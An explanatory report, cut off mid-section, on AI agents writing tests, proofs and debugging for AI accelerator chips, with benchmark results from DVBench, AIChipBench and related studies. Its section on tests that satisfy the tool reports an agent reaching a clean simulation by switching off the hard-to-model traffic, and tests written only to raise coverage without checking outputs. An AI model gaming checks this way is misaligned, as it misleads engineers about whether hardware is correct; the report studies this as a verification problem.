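# AI in hardware verification and board bring-up as an early sign of faster growth in computing power

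## How an AI chip gets from specification to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run or train AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers spend years turning its written specification into working machines in a data centre, and AI tools now do part of that work. If AI is speeding up the making of its own hardware, the effect might show first in verification and bring-up. Verification means checking before manufacture that a design does what its specification says. Bring-up is the first powering, testing and booting of a new chip or board. Much of the work in both is writing code, running it and reading the results, which language models already do in ordinary software. Processing the silicon in a factory still takes months, however quickly the designers finish.

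A queue is a part of an accelerator small enough to follow through every stage. The example here has eight storage slots in a row. The chip's memory controller puts numbers in at one end, and the matrix unit, which multiplies them, takes them out at the other. The queue evens out differences in speed between the two. Every number must come out once, in the order it went in.

### From a written description to a layout

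Chip architects begin with the AI programs that the chip should run and with targets for speed, power and area. They pass on a specification that sets out the chip's functions, its interfaces and these targets. A few lines of it describe the queue, which has eight 32-bit slots and a "full" signal that stops the memory controller from writing.

Design engineers turn the specification into register-transfer-level code, or RTL, which describes what a circuit stores and computes in each clock cycle. The queue's RTL counts occupied slots and raises "full" when the count reaches eight. Suppose the designer routes "full" through a register, a storage element that updates once per cycle, so the signal arrives one cycle late. The eighth number goes in, "full" is still low, and a ninth number overwrites the oldest one in the queue. The error occurs only if the matrix unit pauses long enough for the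 queue to fill while the memory controller is still sending, so the design can run for a long time without losing anything.

Verification engineers work from the same specification and the RTL. They write a testbench, code that feeds inputs to a simulated design and checks its responses. The queue's testbench keeps its own list of every number put in and compares it with what comes out. The engineers also write assertions, formal statements of behaviour that must always hold. An assertion for the queue would be that nothing may enter when all eight slots are occupied and nothing is leaving. The simulator flags the cycle in which an assertion fails, which may be long before a wrong number reaches the output.

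To judge whether they have tested enough, engineers measure coverage, the share of a design's code or listed behaviours that tests have exercised. Code coverage alone is a weak guide, because a test can execute every line of the queue's RTL, including those for "full", and still miss the bug if the memory controller had nothing to send in the one cycle that mattered. So engineers also list situations they want to see, such as "queue full, new number waiting", and count how many have occurred. Reaching the coverage target is called coverage closure, but it doesn't prove the design correct. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues point out in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) that no single coverage measure can establish that verification is complete.

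Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design has a stated property in every reachable state, can go further on small pieces. The queue's control logic tracks where the oldest number sits (eight possibilities) and how many slots are occupied (nine, counting zero), which makes 72 combinations. A proof tool covers them all easily and finds the late "full" signal at once. Simulating every possible content of the queue would be infeasible, because eight slots of 32 bits can hold 2^256 different patterns.

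The next step is physical layout. Software first converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Physical-design engineers then place the gates on the chip, distribute the clock signal and route the wires. They use electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the established software that simulates, checks and lays out chips and boards. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs to this step as the netlist, the timing constraints, the factory's technology data and a library of standard gates. The outputs are a geometric layout and reports on it. A single out-of-date constraints file can cause timing violations.

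Layout may well be where the queue's bug came from. The "full" signal has to cross the chip to the memory controller within one clock cycle. If the queue and the controller are too far apart, engineers usually put a register between them, which adds the one-cycle delay. This changes the RTL, so the verification engineers have to run their tests again. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat verification as running through the whole flow, with results at any stage sending engineers back to an earlier one.

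When the checks are good enough, the people accountable for the design decide it is ready to manufacture. This decision is called sign-off. The next step is tape-out, the release of the finished design to the factory.

### From the factory to the data centre

The factory, usually a contract manufacturer such as TSMC, uses the layout to make a set of masks, the stencils for each layer of the chip. It prints copies of the chip on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant cuts them out and mounts each one with its memory and electrical contacts. The first version is typically labelled A0, and each later version, or stepping, gets a new label, such as B0.

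Post-silicon validation tests these manufactured chips for faults that earlier checks missed. A real chip runs more clock cycles in a second than a simulation of the entire chip runs in a day, so rare coincidences like the one involving the queue start to appear. But engineers can't read most of the signals on a finished chip, whereas in simulation they can read any signal in any cycle.

Meanwhile, other engineers have designed the circuit board, which supplies the accelerator with power and connects it to the rest of the server. They have also written the firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. During bring-up, the chip, board and firmware run together for the first time. Firmware can sometimes work around a fault in the chip. For example, if the designers made the queue's limit adjustable, firmware can set it to seven. The "full" signal still arrives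 a cycle late, but the extra number goes into the empty eighth slot. This slightly reduces performance, but the company doesn't have to make a corrected chip. Once the company is satisfied, it orders wafers in quantity, and server makers build the boards into machines for data centres.

Companies seldom publish how long these stages take. The exception is verification's share of project time, which Siemens EDA, the chip-design software business of the industrial group Siemens, surveys every two years with Wilson Research Group. The *2026 Functional Verification Study*, on Siemens' training site Verification Academy, puts that share at roughly half. The other times in the table are rules of thumb, and a team that reuses much of an earlier design will be faster.

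| Stage | Who does it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Chip architects | Several months |
| RTL | Design engineers | About a year, overlapping with verification |
| Verification | Verification engineers, with much help from designers | Roughly half of project time |
| Physical layout, to tape-out | Physical-design engineers, in-house or contracted | Several months, overlapping with late verification |
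| Manufacture and packaging | Chip factory and packaging plant | Three to six months |
| Post-silicon validation | Validation engineers | Several months to a year |
| Board and firmware | Board and firmware engineers | Begins before chips arrive; bring-up takes weeks to months |
| Volume production | Factory, packaging plant, server makers | Several months to first deliveries, then for the life of the product |

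### Why verification takes so much of the work

One queue has 72 control states, so ten independent queues together have 72^10, or about 3.7 × 10^18. A tool that checked a billion a second would need more than a century to check them all. Proof tools can rule out huge groups of states at a time, but the growth in the number of states still limits the size of design they can handle. Simulation can handle larger designs, but it covers only the cases that its tests happen to reach. Yu, Foster and Fitzpatrick report in *A Survey of Machine Learning Applications in Functional Verification* that simulating a complex design often takes weeks.

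A chip can also be faulty when all its parts are correct. For example, two blocks might send each other data through two bug-free queues. Under some workload, both queues fill and each block is stuck until the other drains its queue. The chip hangs, even though no data is lost and no assertion about the queues fails. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes this kind of failure as increasingly typical: the product fails when hardware, firmware and real workloads are combined, even though its blocks are correct, coverage has closed and proofs have passed.

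Much of the work is interpretation. Specifications are ambiguous, and when a test fails, someone has to work out whether the design, the test or the specification is wrong. According to a SemiWiki article on the Wilson survey, debugging takes up 47% of verification time.

Verification appears to take a larger share of a chip project's staff than of its schedule. According to the 2024 Wilson figures that Zheng and colleagues cite, the average project has a peak of over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers, and the designers spend about half their time on verification. Counting half the designers as verification staff gives about 20 people out of 26. This estimate is rough, because the two peaks may fall in different months and the count leaves out layout engineers. For processors, the SemiWiki article gives a ratio of roughly five verification engineers to one designer.

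Many papers open with a bigger number. Zheng and colleagues write that verification takes up an estimated 60–70% of development cost and schedule, citing two earlier surveys. The preprint of one, *A Survey of Research in Large Language Models for Electronic Design Automation* (Pan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), contains no such figure. In the other, Yu and colleagues report only that verification takes about as long as design.

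The 70% figure is old folklore. In *Part 4* of Siemens' series of posts on the 2010 Wilson survey, Harry Foster, who designs the survey, complained that every verification paper sent for review seemed to begin with "seventy percent" and that the figure had never had a reliable source. He had measured medians of 50% of project time in 2007 and 55% in 2010. A later Siemens post argued that asking engineers how much effort they spend would not work, because they had all read the 70% figure and would repeat it. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* gives an average of 53% for 2018, hardly changed since 2012.

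So half is the better figure, though projects vary widely around it. In another post on the survey, Siemens notes that projects at the low end mostly assemble already verified blocks, while those at the high end contain a lot of new design. An accelerator with a new matrix unit is probably nearer the high end.

### What a late bug costs, and how often one gets through

If a simulation catches the queue's bug, engineers change a line of RTL and rerun the tests. Once layout has begun, the physical-design engineers must also redo part of the netlist and wiring and recheck the timing. After tape-out, if firmware can't work around the fault, the company needs a respin, another manufacturing run to correct or improve the chip. A respin requires new masks and can delay delivery by months. Industry estimates put the price of a full set of masks for the most advanced processes above ten million dollars,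 excluding wafers and lost sales. If the chip is already in use in data centres, the same bug may require replacing hardware. Yu and colleagues describe the cost of a fix as growing exponentially from stage to stage, but give no figures.

Most chips now need at least one respin. The usual measure is first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured version is good enough for production. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 32% for 2020, 24% for 2022 and 14% for 2024. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, published in September 2026, Foster reports 5%. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Foster as saying that the share of projects running late rose from about two-thirds to 75% in the 2024 survey. Most projects in the 2026 study also ran late.

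The downward trend is believable, but the exact size of the drop is less certain. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that in 2024 the survey stopped recruiting from industry lists and began using a commercial sample provider, so the fall from 24% to 14% compares two differently chosen groups. (Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), however, still describes a sample drawn from industry lists.) The fall from 14% to 5% is more reliable because both surveys recruited in the same way. But the 2026 edition had only 320 respondents on chip projects, so 5% is about 16 people, and it drew especially many from processor and accelerator projects, which are hard to get right. Siemens also sells verification software.

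Foster declines to single out one cause. One clue, from a 2025 Siemens post, is that the decline up to 2024 was especially large among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. These include the hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud data centres. Several hyperscalers design AI accelerators.

Drawing on the 2020 and 2022 surveys, Yu and colleagues attribute about half of respins to functional bugs like the one in the queue. In 2026, respondents also reported firmware, power, clocking, timing, safety and security as contributors. Many respins would still be needed even if an AI tool found every logic error in the RTL.

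## Writing tests and proofs before manufacture

Verification engineers mostly produce text: feature lists, test plans, testbench code and assertions. Language models can write all of it, and a simulator can try out the result on a small block in seconds. So an agent, a language model that repeatedly runs tools and acts on their output, can go through the whole verification cycle without a person. But finishing the cycle doesn't show that the tests are good, because even full coverage doesn't prove a design correct.

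### An agent's verification loop

*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for verification agents. One of its designs is an eight-slot queue from the open-source processor CVA6. The experts' published answers for this queue show what each step of the loop should produce.

The agent first reads the specification and the block's list of inputs and outputs, then writes a feature list of everything the block should do that can be checked from outside. The experts' list for the CVA6 queue has four entries. The entry on capacity is easy to test incorrectly. The queue reports how many numbers it holds on a three-bit output, which can count only to seven, so the output reads zero both when the queue is empty and when it is full. A test that takes zero to mean "empty" is therefore wrong.

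The next step is a test plan that lists, for each feature, how to reach the situation to be tested, what inputs to apply, what output to expect and in which cycle to check for it. The experts' plan tests capacity by filling the queue one number at a time, emptying it the same way, and reading and writing in the same cycle, once with one number in the queue and once with seven.

The agent then writes the testbench, usually in the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), the industry's standard framework. In a UVM testbench, a driver applies inputs and a monitor records outputs. A reference model predicts the correct outputs from the inputs alone, and a scoreboard compares these predictions with the recorded outputs. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) puts the testbench for a bridge, a modest block that translates between two on-chip communication standards,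 at 3,000–8,000 lines of code and 40–100 hours of engineering.

The agent then works in two feedback loops. In the fast one, it compiles the testbench and uses the error messages to correct the code until it runs. In the slow one, it simulates the design, reads the coverage report and writes more tests for whatever the report lists as unexercised, until it reaches the coverage target or runs out of budget. It also has to diagnose any check that fails.

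The coverage report rests on a simple formula:

coverage = 100% × (items that at least one test has exercised) ÷ (all items)

Coverage can be measured over lines of code, branch outcomes or situations that engineers have listed. Suppose a block has 200 lines. One test runs 150 of them, and another runs 120, of which 20 are new. Together they cover 170 lines, or 85%. A further test raises coverage only if it reaches something new, so agents usually aim each test at a particular gap.

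### A queue that corrupts data at 100% coverage

Another example is a four-slot queue with a different bug. To save power, the designer made the queue skip a write when the incoming number equals the one just ahead of it. By mistake, the queue also fails to count the skipped number. If the memory controller sends 7, 7, 3, the matrix unit receives 7, 3. Every later number arrives one place early, and the queue raises no error signal. Qian and colleagues planted a bug of this kind in the CVA6 queue.

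An agent's first test writes 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the queue, tries to write a fifth number while it is full, and then reads everything out. The numbers come out in the right order. The test has run every line of code, taken every branch both ways and produced every listed situation. Only condition coverage, which measures whether each part of a compound condition has been both true and false, is still below 100%, because no number has yet equalled the one ahead of it.

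The agent finds this gap in the report and adds a test that writes 7 twice. The test raises condition coverage to 100% and also triggers the bug, so the second 7 disappears. But the agent wrote the test only to raise coverage, so it supplies inputs without checking the output. The simulation ends without an error, and the report shows 100% on every measure.

A scoreboard would catch the bug. It has two 7s on its own list, only one comes out, and then the queue reports that it is empty. An assertion would catch it even sooner: if a number enters and none leaves, the count of occupied slots must be one higher in the next cycle. In SystemVerilog, the usual language for assertions, this is

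`(write && !full && !read) |=> (count == $past(count) + 1)`

where `|=>` means "then, in the next cycle".

Neither check would have helped with the first test alone, because its four numbers were all different. Random numbers are little better, because two independent random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion tries. Even a billion random writes would have about a one-in-five chance of triggering the bug, so someone has to think of repeated values when planning the tests.

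The best agent in DVBench had a similar problem with the real CVA6 queue. Its final simulation recorded 16,423 observations without an error. The testbench met all coverage targets and its reference model was exact, yet it caught only four of the ten bugs the experts had planted. One missed bug lets stored data change during the high half of the clock cycle. The agent's driver changed its inputs only during the low half, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed it. None of the 13 agents in the study completed this task.

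### Working with a proof engine

A formal verification engine takes a design and an assertion and looks for either a proof that the assertion always holds or a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that breaks it. It needs no test inputs. Given the assertion about the slot count, an engine would find the bug that dropped the 7. Its counterexample would be to write any number into the empty queue and then write the same number again.

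Proving that a correct design is correct can be harder. The basic method is induction, in which the engine shows that the assertion holds after reset and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. For example, a bug-free four-slot queue might store its count of filled slots separately from its "full" signal, with the assertion that the count never exceeds four. The assertion holds after reset because the count is zero. For the second step, the engine can start from any state that satisfies the assertion, including one where the count is four but "full" is low. From there the queue would accept another entry and the count would become five. The induction fails even though the real queue never enters that state, because the assertion doesn't rule it out.

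The remedy is to add a helper statement, or lemma, that "full" is high exactly when the count is four. Induction then works. If the count is below four, one write raises it to at most four, and "full" goes high when the count reaches four. If the count is already four, "full" is high and blocks the write.

A leading algorithm called IC3 searches for such lemmas automatically. As *LeGend* (2026) describes it, IC3 builds a series of approximate sets of states, one for each number of cycles since reset. When a set contains a state that could lead to a violation, IC3 tries to show that the design can't reach it. It then drops details from the state's description one at a time, so that a single lemma excludes many states. The proof is complete when two successive sets are the same.

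This search works through details without considering what the circuit is for. A language model can use the design's meaning. For example, it can guess how signals named "count" and "full" in a queue are related. In *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), six models proposed lemmas for 109 verification tasks. *CIll* (2026) adds a loop that returns counterexamples to the model until its lemmas make the induction work. *Agentic-IC3* (2026) puts an agent inside the algorithm, where it proposes lemmas and steers the search. Solvers check the proposals in each case, so a wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof. Many problems remain for such methods, including 46 in the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition that no entered tool solved, according to *CIll*. Valid lemmas are not always enough. In *Large Lemma Miners*, the models proposed valid lemmas for one large buffer, but the check that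 followed exceeded its two-minute limit.

Proving an assertion is also of little use if the assertion is weak. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2025 write assertions for 83 open-source designs, based on the designs' specifications. Between 78% and 95% of the output was valid code. For GPT-5.2, the proof engine proved about 22 of every 30 assertions on a correct version of the design. Wu and colleagues then planted 20 bugs in each design, one at a time. The proved assertions from a single run caught only 5% to 12% of the bugs, depending on the model, and combining three runs raised the best figure to 19%. Many of the assertions were true but weak. GPT-5.2's assertions were connected to 62% of the logic on average, but the proofs depended on only 22% of it.

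### Raising coverage within a prepared setup

Agents score much better when their only task is to raise coverage and someone else has prepared the rest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Cov*, trained a small, four-billion-parameter model solely to raise coverage. During training, the model drafts several testbenches for a design, and the simulator measures each one. A larger model then revises the worst draft, and the revision becomes training data only if it raises coverage by a set amount. In the last stage, the small model revises its own drafts.

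The trained model reached an expert-set coverage threshold on 69.2% of 83 designs, up from 28.4% before training, and outperformed the larger model used to train it (63.9%). Simulator feedback accounts for much of this result, since the trained model passed on 48.2% of designs at the first attempt, 62.7% after one round of feedback and 69.2% after three. Zhang and colleagues expressly exclude bug detection from the evaluation, so a testbench that checks nothing can get a full score.

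Lowe, Hilaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Cov*, used an older general model, GPT-4o, without further training. It writes its first tests from the specification and the list of ports. Only then does it see the design's code, with the unexercised lines marked, and it has up to 20 rounds to reach them. On 26 designs of 14 to 4,492 lines, the best merged results averaged 91% line coverage, and 16 designs reached 100%. Size mattered: the two largest designs reached only 56% and 49%. (The abstract gives 49% as the most that complex designs reached, but in the detailed results it is the lowest score.)

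*AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also checks outputs. It tests hardware blocks that software controls through registers, which are small storage locations with fixed addresses. Ordinary software, not a language model, turns the design's official register map into a model of what each register should contain. The language model plans and writes tests, and the system discards any that crash twice. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 80.9% of the remaining tests passed on nine correct designs, with 74.5% line coverage and 88.4% branch coverage. A run took about 150 seconds and cost about $0.11. When the same model had to write everything in one go, it produced no working setup for any of the nine designs.

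The 80.9% excludes discarded tests, so it is a poor measure of how often the model initially writes a usable test. Line coverage also stuck at 37% on one encryption block, where the tests read and wrote the registers but never went through the full sequence of loading a key, loading a message, starting the engine and collecting the result. AI accelerators consist largely of arithmetic hardware that needs sequences like this, so they may be harder for AgentDV than the timers and serial ports it did best on.

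### Building the whole environment

DVBench, published in November 2026, has 95 tasks, with designs ranging from 142 to 22,722 lines of code. The agent starts with an empty folder, a specification and a list of ports. It has 300 turns to write the feature list, the test plan, the reference model and a complete UVM testbench. It can simulate its testbench against the correct design but can't see that design's code.

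To succeed, the testbench must compile, accept the correct design, catch all ten planted bugs and reach 90% on four kinds of code coverage. The reference model must also match the correct design's outputs exactly on a separate set of inputs. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex agent software, completed 20 tasks, or 21.05%. It completed five of the six easiest tasks and two of the 21 hardest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code completed 16 tasks overall.

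The score is low partly because a task must pass every check. All 95 of the best agent's testbenches compiled, and 90 accepted the correct design. The agent wrote an exact reference model for 67 tasks, caught all ten bugs on 53 and met the coverage targets on 35. If these results were independent, only about 14% of tasks would pass them all. The narrower studies each use one or two of these checks.

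The agents in the narrower studies also start with more information:

| Study | Sees the design's code | Sees coverage results | Source of expected outputs | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not scored | 69.2% of designs reach the coverage threshold |
| Lowe and colleagues | After the first tests | Yes | Not scored | 91% average line coverage |
| Goli and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Official register map | 80.9% of runnable tests pass |
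| Qian and colleagues | No | No | The agent's own reference model | 21.05% of tasks completed |

DVBench is harder than the real job in one respect, because agents don't get the coverage reports that working engineers do. Coverage was also the best agent's most common failure, on 60 of 95 tasks, and some of those failures might disappear if it could see its gaps. The all-or-nothing scoring also gives no credit for useful partial work. The best agent's testbenches caught 86% of planted bugs on average, and each task took about 16 minutes. An engineer might find such a testbench useful as a first draft, though finding what it misses may be the slowest part of the job.

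Qian and colleagues conclude that failures often begin with incomplete feature lists and test plans and carry through to later stages. They scored both documents against the experts' versions. Each planned test was marked on its setup, inputs, expected result, timing and checking, and its score was the lowest of the five marks, because a test missing any one of these can't catch the bug. Across the 13 agents, overall success had a correlation of 0.86 with feature list scores and 0.89 with test plan scores.

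There are only thirteen points, and a stronger model will tend to do better at everything. The correlation for test plans is still about 0.80 without the weakest model's three entries, so the link doesn't depend on that model. There are exceptions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 43% on test plans but completed 16 tasks, while one of the OpenAI agents scored 78% and completed 15.

The failures are better evidence. Qian and colleagues examined 50 selected failures of the best agent, from an earlier round of the study. In 35 of them, the tests never created the situation that would have exposed the bug. For example, one block should accept only network packets with a particular type code. The agent tried various wrong codes, but never one that differed only in the last bit, so it missed a bug in how the block compared that bit. Another 13 failures came from errors in the reference model, and two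 from simulations that ran too long. The best agent scored 94% on feature lists but 77% on test plans. It usually recognised what the block should do, but more often failed to work out which inputs would distinguish a correct block from a slightly faulty one.

### Tests that satisfy the tool and miss the intent

The main objection to generated tests is that they can pass the available checks without capturing what the designers meant. Zheng and colleagues make this point about assertions, repairs and proofs as well as tests.

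This can happen when the agent misreads the specification and builds the same mistake into both its inputs and its reference model, so the inputs don't expose the model's error. The best DVBench agent's testbenches accepted the correct design on 90 tasks, but on 26 of those the reference model failed on inputs that the agent had not chosen.

An agent that sees the design's code can copy its bugs. An assertion based on faulty code may describe what the code does rather than what it should do, and the engine will then prove it. Wu and colleagues gave their model the faulty code along with the specification. This helped on some designs, where the bug stood out, but on two larger ones the model caught fewer bugs than when it had the correct code. For this reason, Lowe and colleagues withhold the code until the first tests exist. The drawback, as Zheng and colleagues note, is that specifications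 are often too abstract to show which signal to check in which cycle.

An agent may also pass by removing the difficult case. In one DVBench run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent 253 turns on a queue for a processor's instruction fetcher, and its reference model repeatedly failed to match the correct design. The agent got a clean simulation only after switching off some of the traffic involving wrongly predicted branches. On the separate inputs, its reference model was still wrong at 1,888 of 24,561 points.

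One reply is to take the expected results from somewhere other than the language model, as Goli and colleagues do with the register map. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) similarly separates coverage from data checking. Vedantam's agent raised coverage on three small designs from 91.7%, 88.9% and 67.4% to 100% in all 12 logged runs. A separate monitor watched the data passing through one design, a queue that writes on one clock and reads on another. It found a bug in Vedantam's own hand-written testbench, which had been in use for more than 50 days. The testbench timed some of its reads by the write clock and so sometimes read extra numbers.

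This is good evidence for separate checkers, but little evidence about AI-written tests. The monitor ran automatically only on the hand-written testbench. Vedantam tried it on one AI-written test, where all 463 checks passed, and did not measure how often a test raises coverage with invalid inputs.

Another reply is to plant bugs and count how many the tests catch, which exposes tests that check nothing. The result depends on which bugs are planted. Wu and colleagues generated theirs automatically as small local edits, while the DVBench team designed each one around a requirement in the specification. Both groups started from a correct version of every design. Engineers on a chip project have no such version, so they can plant bugs only in the current design. If that design and the tests are based on the same misreading of the specification, the tests may catch every planted bug and still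 miss the error the misreading caused.

Proof engines address a different part of the objection. They cover every possible input, so a gap in the test plan doesn't matter for the properties they prove. But they prove only what the assertion states, and some assertions are true only because the condition they describe never occurs. For example, "If a fifth number enters the four-slot queue, an alarm goes off" is true of any queue that never accepts a fifth number, even one with no alarm.

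All three methods work better when someone who understands the specification has defined correct behaviour. Nineteen experts spent three months building the tasks and reference answers for DVBench.

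## Tracing and repairing faults in a simulated design

When a check fails in simulation, the simulator reports which value was wrong and in which cycle. The faulty line of code may be in a different block, and the error may have started thousands of cycles earlier. Engineers have to trace the error back to its cause, which is a large part of why debugging takes nearly half of verification time.

### Following a wrong number back to its cause

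Take the eight-slot queue whose "full" signal arrives one cycle late. Suppose the scoreboard reports in cycle 140 that the matrix unit received the ninth number when it should have received the first. The engineer opens the waveform, a recording of the signals' values over time, next to the RTL and goes back and forth between them:

1. In the code, the output comes from whichever slot the read pointer selects. In the waveform, the pointer correctly selects slot 0, so the content of slot 0 must be wrong.
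2. Slot 0 last changed in cycle 108, 32 cycles before the failure.
3. In the code, a slot can change only if "write" is high and "full" is low. Both were true in cycle 108, although all eight slots were occupied.
4. In the code, "full" passes through a register, so it rose only in cycle 109.

The engineer still has to choose a repair. Removing the register would make the test pass but bring back the timing problem it solved. A safer repair is to raise "full" when seven slots are occupied, which leaves room for the number already on its way. The engineer then reruns the other tests, because changing one signal can break something that used to work.

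### Turning recordings into a database

A language model can read the queue's RTL easily, but the waveform can be too large for its context window. The common text format for waveforms, the value change dump, lists every change of every signal in chronological order. Yang, Lobov and Karpati (2026) report in *Back to the Future* that these files exceed 10 gigabytes for large blocks. Their test data took up 4.2 gigabytes for 18,450 signals. At about four characters per token, that is roughly a billion tokens, or a thousand times the capacity of a one-million-token context window.

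The format is also poorly suited to this kind of search. It records a signal only when the signal changes, and most of the entries are clock ticks. Finding a signal's value in cycle 108 therefore means searching back to its last change, past all the changes in other signals since then.

Even short waveform recordings can distract a model. *ChipBench* (2026) includes 89 debugging cases, in which models get a faulty design with or without its waveforms. A later comparison in *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the waveforms improved the results of 8 models and worsened those of 13.

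One remedy is to give the model a tool that does the searching. NVIDIA's VerilogCoder, an earlier agent that writes RTL, has a tool that parses the code into a tree and uses the tree to trace signals back through the waveform. NVIDIA's *Configurable Graph-Based Task Solving with the Marco Multi-AI Agent Framework* reports that VerilogCoder solved 94.2% of a standard set of small coding problems. Yang and colleagues, two of whom work at Google and Google DeepMind, object that such tracing has been limited to small examples.

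Their system, Back-to-the-Future, converts the recording into a database with two tables. One lists the signals, and the other lists each change with its time and new value. For step 2 of the queue example, an agent could send a query like this:

`SELECT time, value FROM signal_changes WHERE signal_id = 17 AND time <= 140 ORDER BY time DESC LIMIT 1`

The answer to a query is a single row, however large the recording of the simulation. One agent splits an engineer's question into parts, a second writes the queries, and a third checks assertions and links signals to the source code. A fourth reviews the queries before the engineer gets a diagnosis. If an assertion fails, the system looks up when it failed and the earlier values of its signals.

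The conversion also discards data. Leaving out the clock shrank the database from 1,420 to 480 megabytes and made queries about three times as fast. Leaving out signals that never changed brought it down to 395 megabytes. The most aggressive setting, which also drops signals that change less often than average, cut it to 185 megabytes but lost more than a third of the signal activity that the authors wanted to keep. That setting would be a bad choice for the queue, because "full" might rise only once in the whole recording. Dropping signals that never change carries a similar risk, since a "full" signal that never rises is an important clue.

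Yang and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 150 questions with answers written by experts. It answered 143 correctly (95.33%). It made no errors when counting a signal's changes or finding when a signal first took a given value, and scored 95% on reading a value at a given time. It was weaker at finding the source file for a signal (87.5%) and at checking assertions about fixed design parameters (84.6%).

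Most of these questions correspond to one step of the engineer's search. An agent that gets 95.33% of steps right would complete ten in a row only about 62% of the time, if its errors were independent and it never noticed them. The test recordings covered windows of 50 to 800 nanoseconds, or at most 800 cycles of a one-gigahertz clock. In a long simulation, someone would first have to work out which window to extract. Yang and colleagues leave tracing a fault through several linked causes to future work, as well as the changes needed for full-chip recordings.

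The paper concludes that access to data, rather than model ability, limits waveform debugging. The 95% figure supports this for lookups, but no stronger model was tested on the same database, so the result provides little evidence about whole searches.

A failed proof is easier to trace in one way, because the engine's counterexample is usually short and contains only what is needed to break the assertion. FVDebug, a tool that NVIDIA researchers described in 2025, turns the counterexample into a graph. Each node is a signal's value in one cycle, with links to the earlier values that caused it. A language model reviews the nodes in batches and lists reasons for and against each one being the fault. An agent then explores the suspicious nodes, writes an explanation of the failure and proposes changes to the RTL. Finding the fault requires the specification as well as the code, because the design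 may be correct and the assertion wrong. The engine may also have used inputs that the real memory controller would never send, and the repair is then to add an assumption about the inputs.

### Debugging hardware that runs language models

AIChipBench, published in November 2026, tests whether agents can build and debug AI accelerators. Its tasks involve decoders, circuits that run a language model to produce text one token at a time. At each step, a decoder scores every possible next token and stores values for later steps, many of them in a cache of information about earlier tokens.

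Wang and colleagues used small open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The hardware was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture. These decoders are slow by data-centre standards. The reference design for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters produces about four tokens a second. The designs are still large, at about 7,000 to 32,000 lines of RTL.

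The four agents, which ran on Sol 5.6, Astra 6, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, made 9,136 attempts in total. An agent could simulate its design against public tests, within limits on time, tool use and output. After the agent submitted its design, the evaluators froze it and ran hidden tests with new inputs, resets and memory delays. A separate program, the oracle, supplied the exact output and stored values expected at every step.

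#### A duplicated cache entry

Wang and colleagues built a small decoder to show why the stored values matter. Two of its modules use a handshake to pass results. The sender signals that its data is valid, the receiver signals that it is ready, and the transfer happens in a cycle when both signals are high. The cache should save each result once, when the transfer happens, but the faulty version saves whenever the data is valid.

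The decoder's cache saves a result on every cycle that the result is valid. It correctly saves the result once if the receiver is ready immediately, but saves it three times if the receiver is busy for two cycles. After the second transfer, the cache held four entries instead of two. The output was still correct at that point, because the error reaches the output only when a later step reads the cache.

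At the fifth transfer, the scores for the four possible tokens were 12, 12, −6 and −5, when they should have been 13, 12, −6 and −6. The decoder still chose the right token, but it chose a wrong one at the sixth transfer, four transfers after the fault. A test that compared only the chosen tokens and stopped after five transfers would have passed the design.

The repair is one line of code that saves the entry only when the receiver accepts the transfer. A partial repair can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues protected the cached data but not the records kept about it, every output became correct but the stored values were still wrong.

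#### What the agent learns from a failed test

In the main experiment, the agents attempted three decoder tasks with three kinds of feedback. In some attempts, they saw only output errors. In others, they also saw a warning that some stored value was wrong. In the rest, they saw the first wrong stored value, its location and the value expected there. The agents made 384 attempts with each kind of feedback.

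| Result | Output errors only | Warning about stored values | First wrong stored value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted designs | 144 (38%) | 208 (54%) | 295 (77%) |
| Attempts that found their stored-value fault | Not compared | 142 of 169 | 151 of 166 |
| Attempts that repaired it | Not compared | 87 of 169 | 123 of 166 |

Showing agents the first wrong value raised acceptance for every agent on every task, by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points over showing output errors alone. It also cut the agent time per accepted design from 13.4 to 6.5 hours, counting failed attempts. Agents that received only the warning found the fault nearly as often as those shown the value, but repaired it much less often. Knowing that something is wrong inside the design seems to be enough to start a search, but an exact location helps the agent complete the repair.

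This is stronger evidence than the Back-to-the-Future test that a lack of information limits agents, because the models and tasks stayed the same and only the feedback changed. But the two systems supply different information. A waveform database can return any stored value without indicating whether it is correct. The oracle supplies the correct value, but someone has to write the oracle first. Writing one is easier for a language-model decoder than for many other circuits, because the decoder's arithmetic already exists as software. The tasks also fixed the structure of the design, which helped by providing an agreed set of stored values to compare. Neither kind of information is available in this form on a manufactured chip, where engineers can't read most signals.

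#### Accepted designs that were still wrong

Wang and colleagues later retested 69 accepted designs. Each design processed eight new token sequences under four conditions, for a total of 32 runs per design. In 45 designs, at least one run went wrong within the first 32 steps, the length the original tests required.

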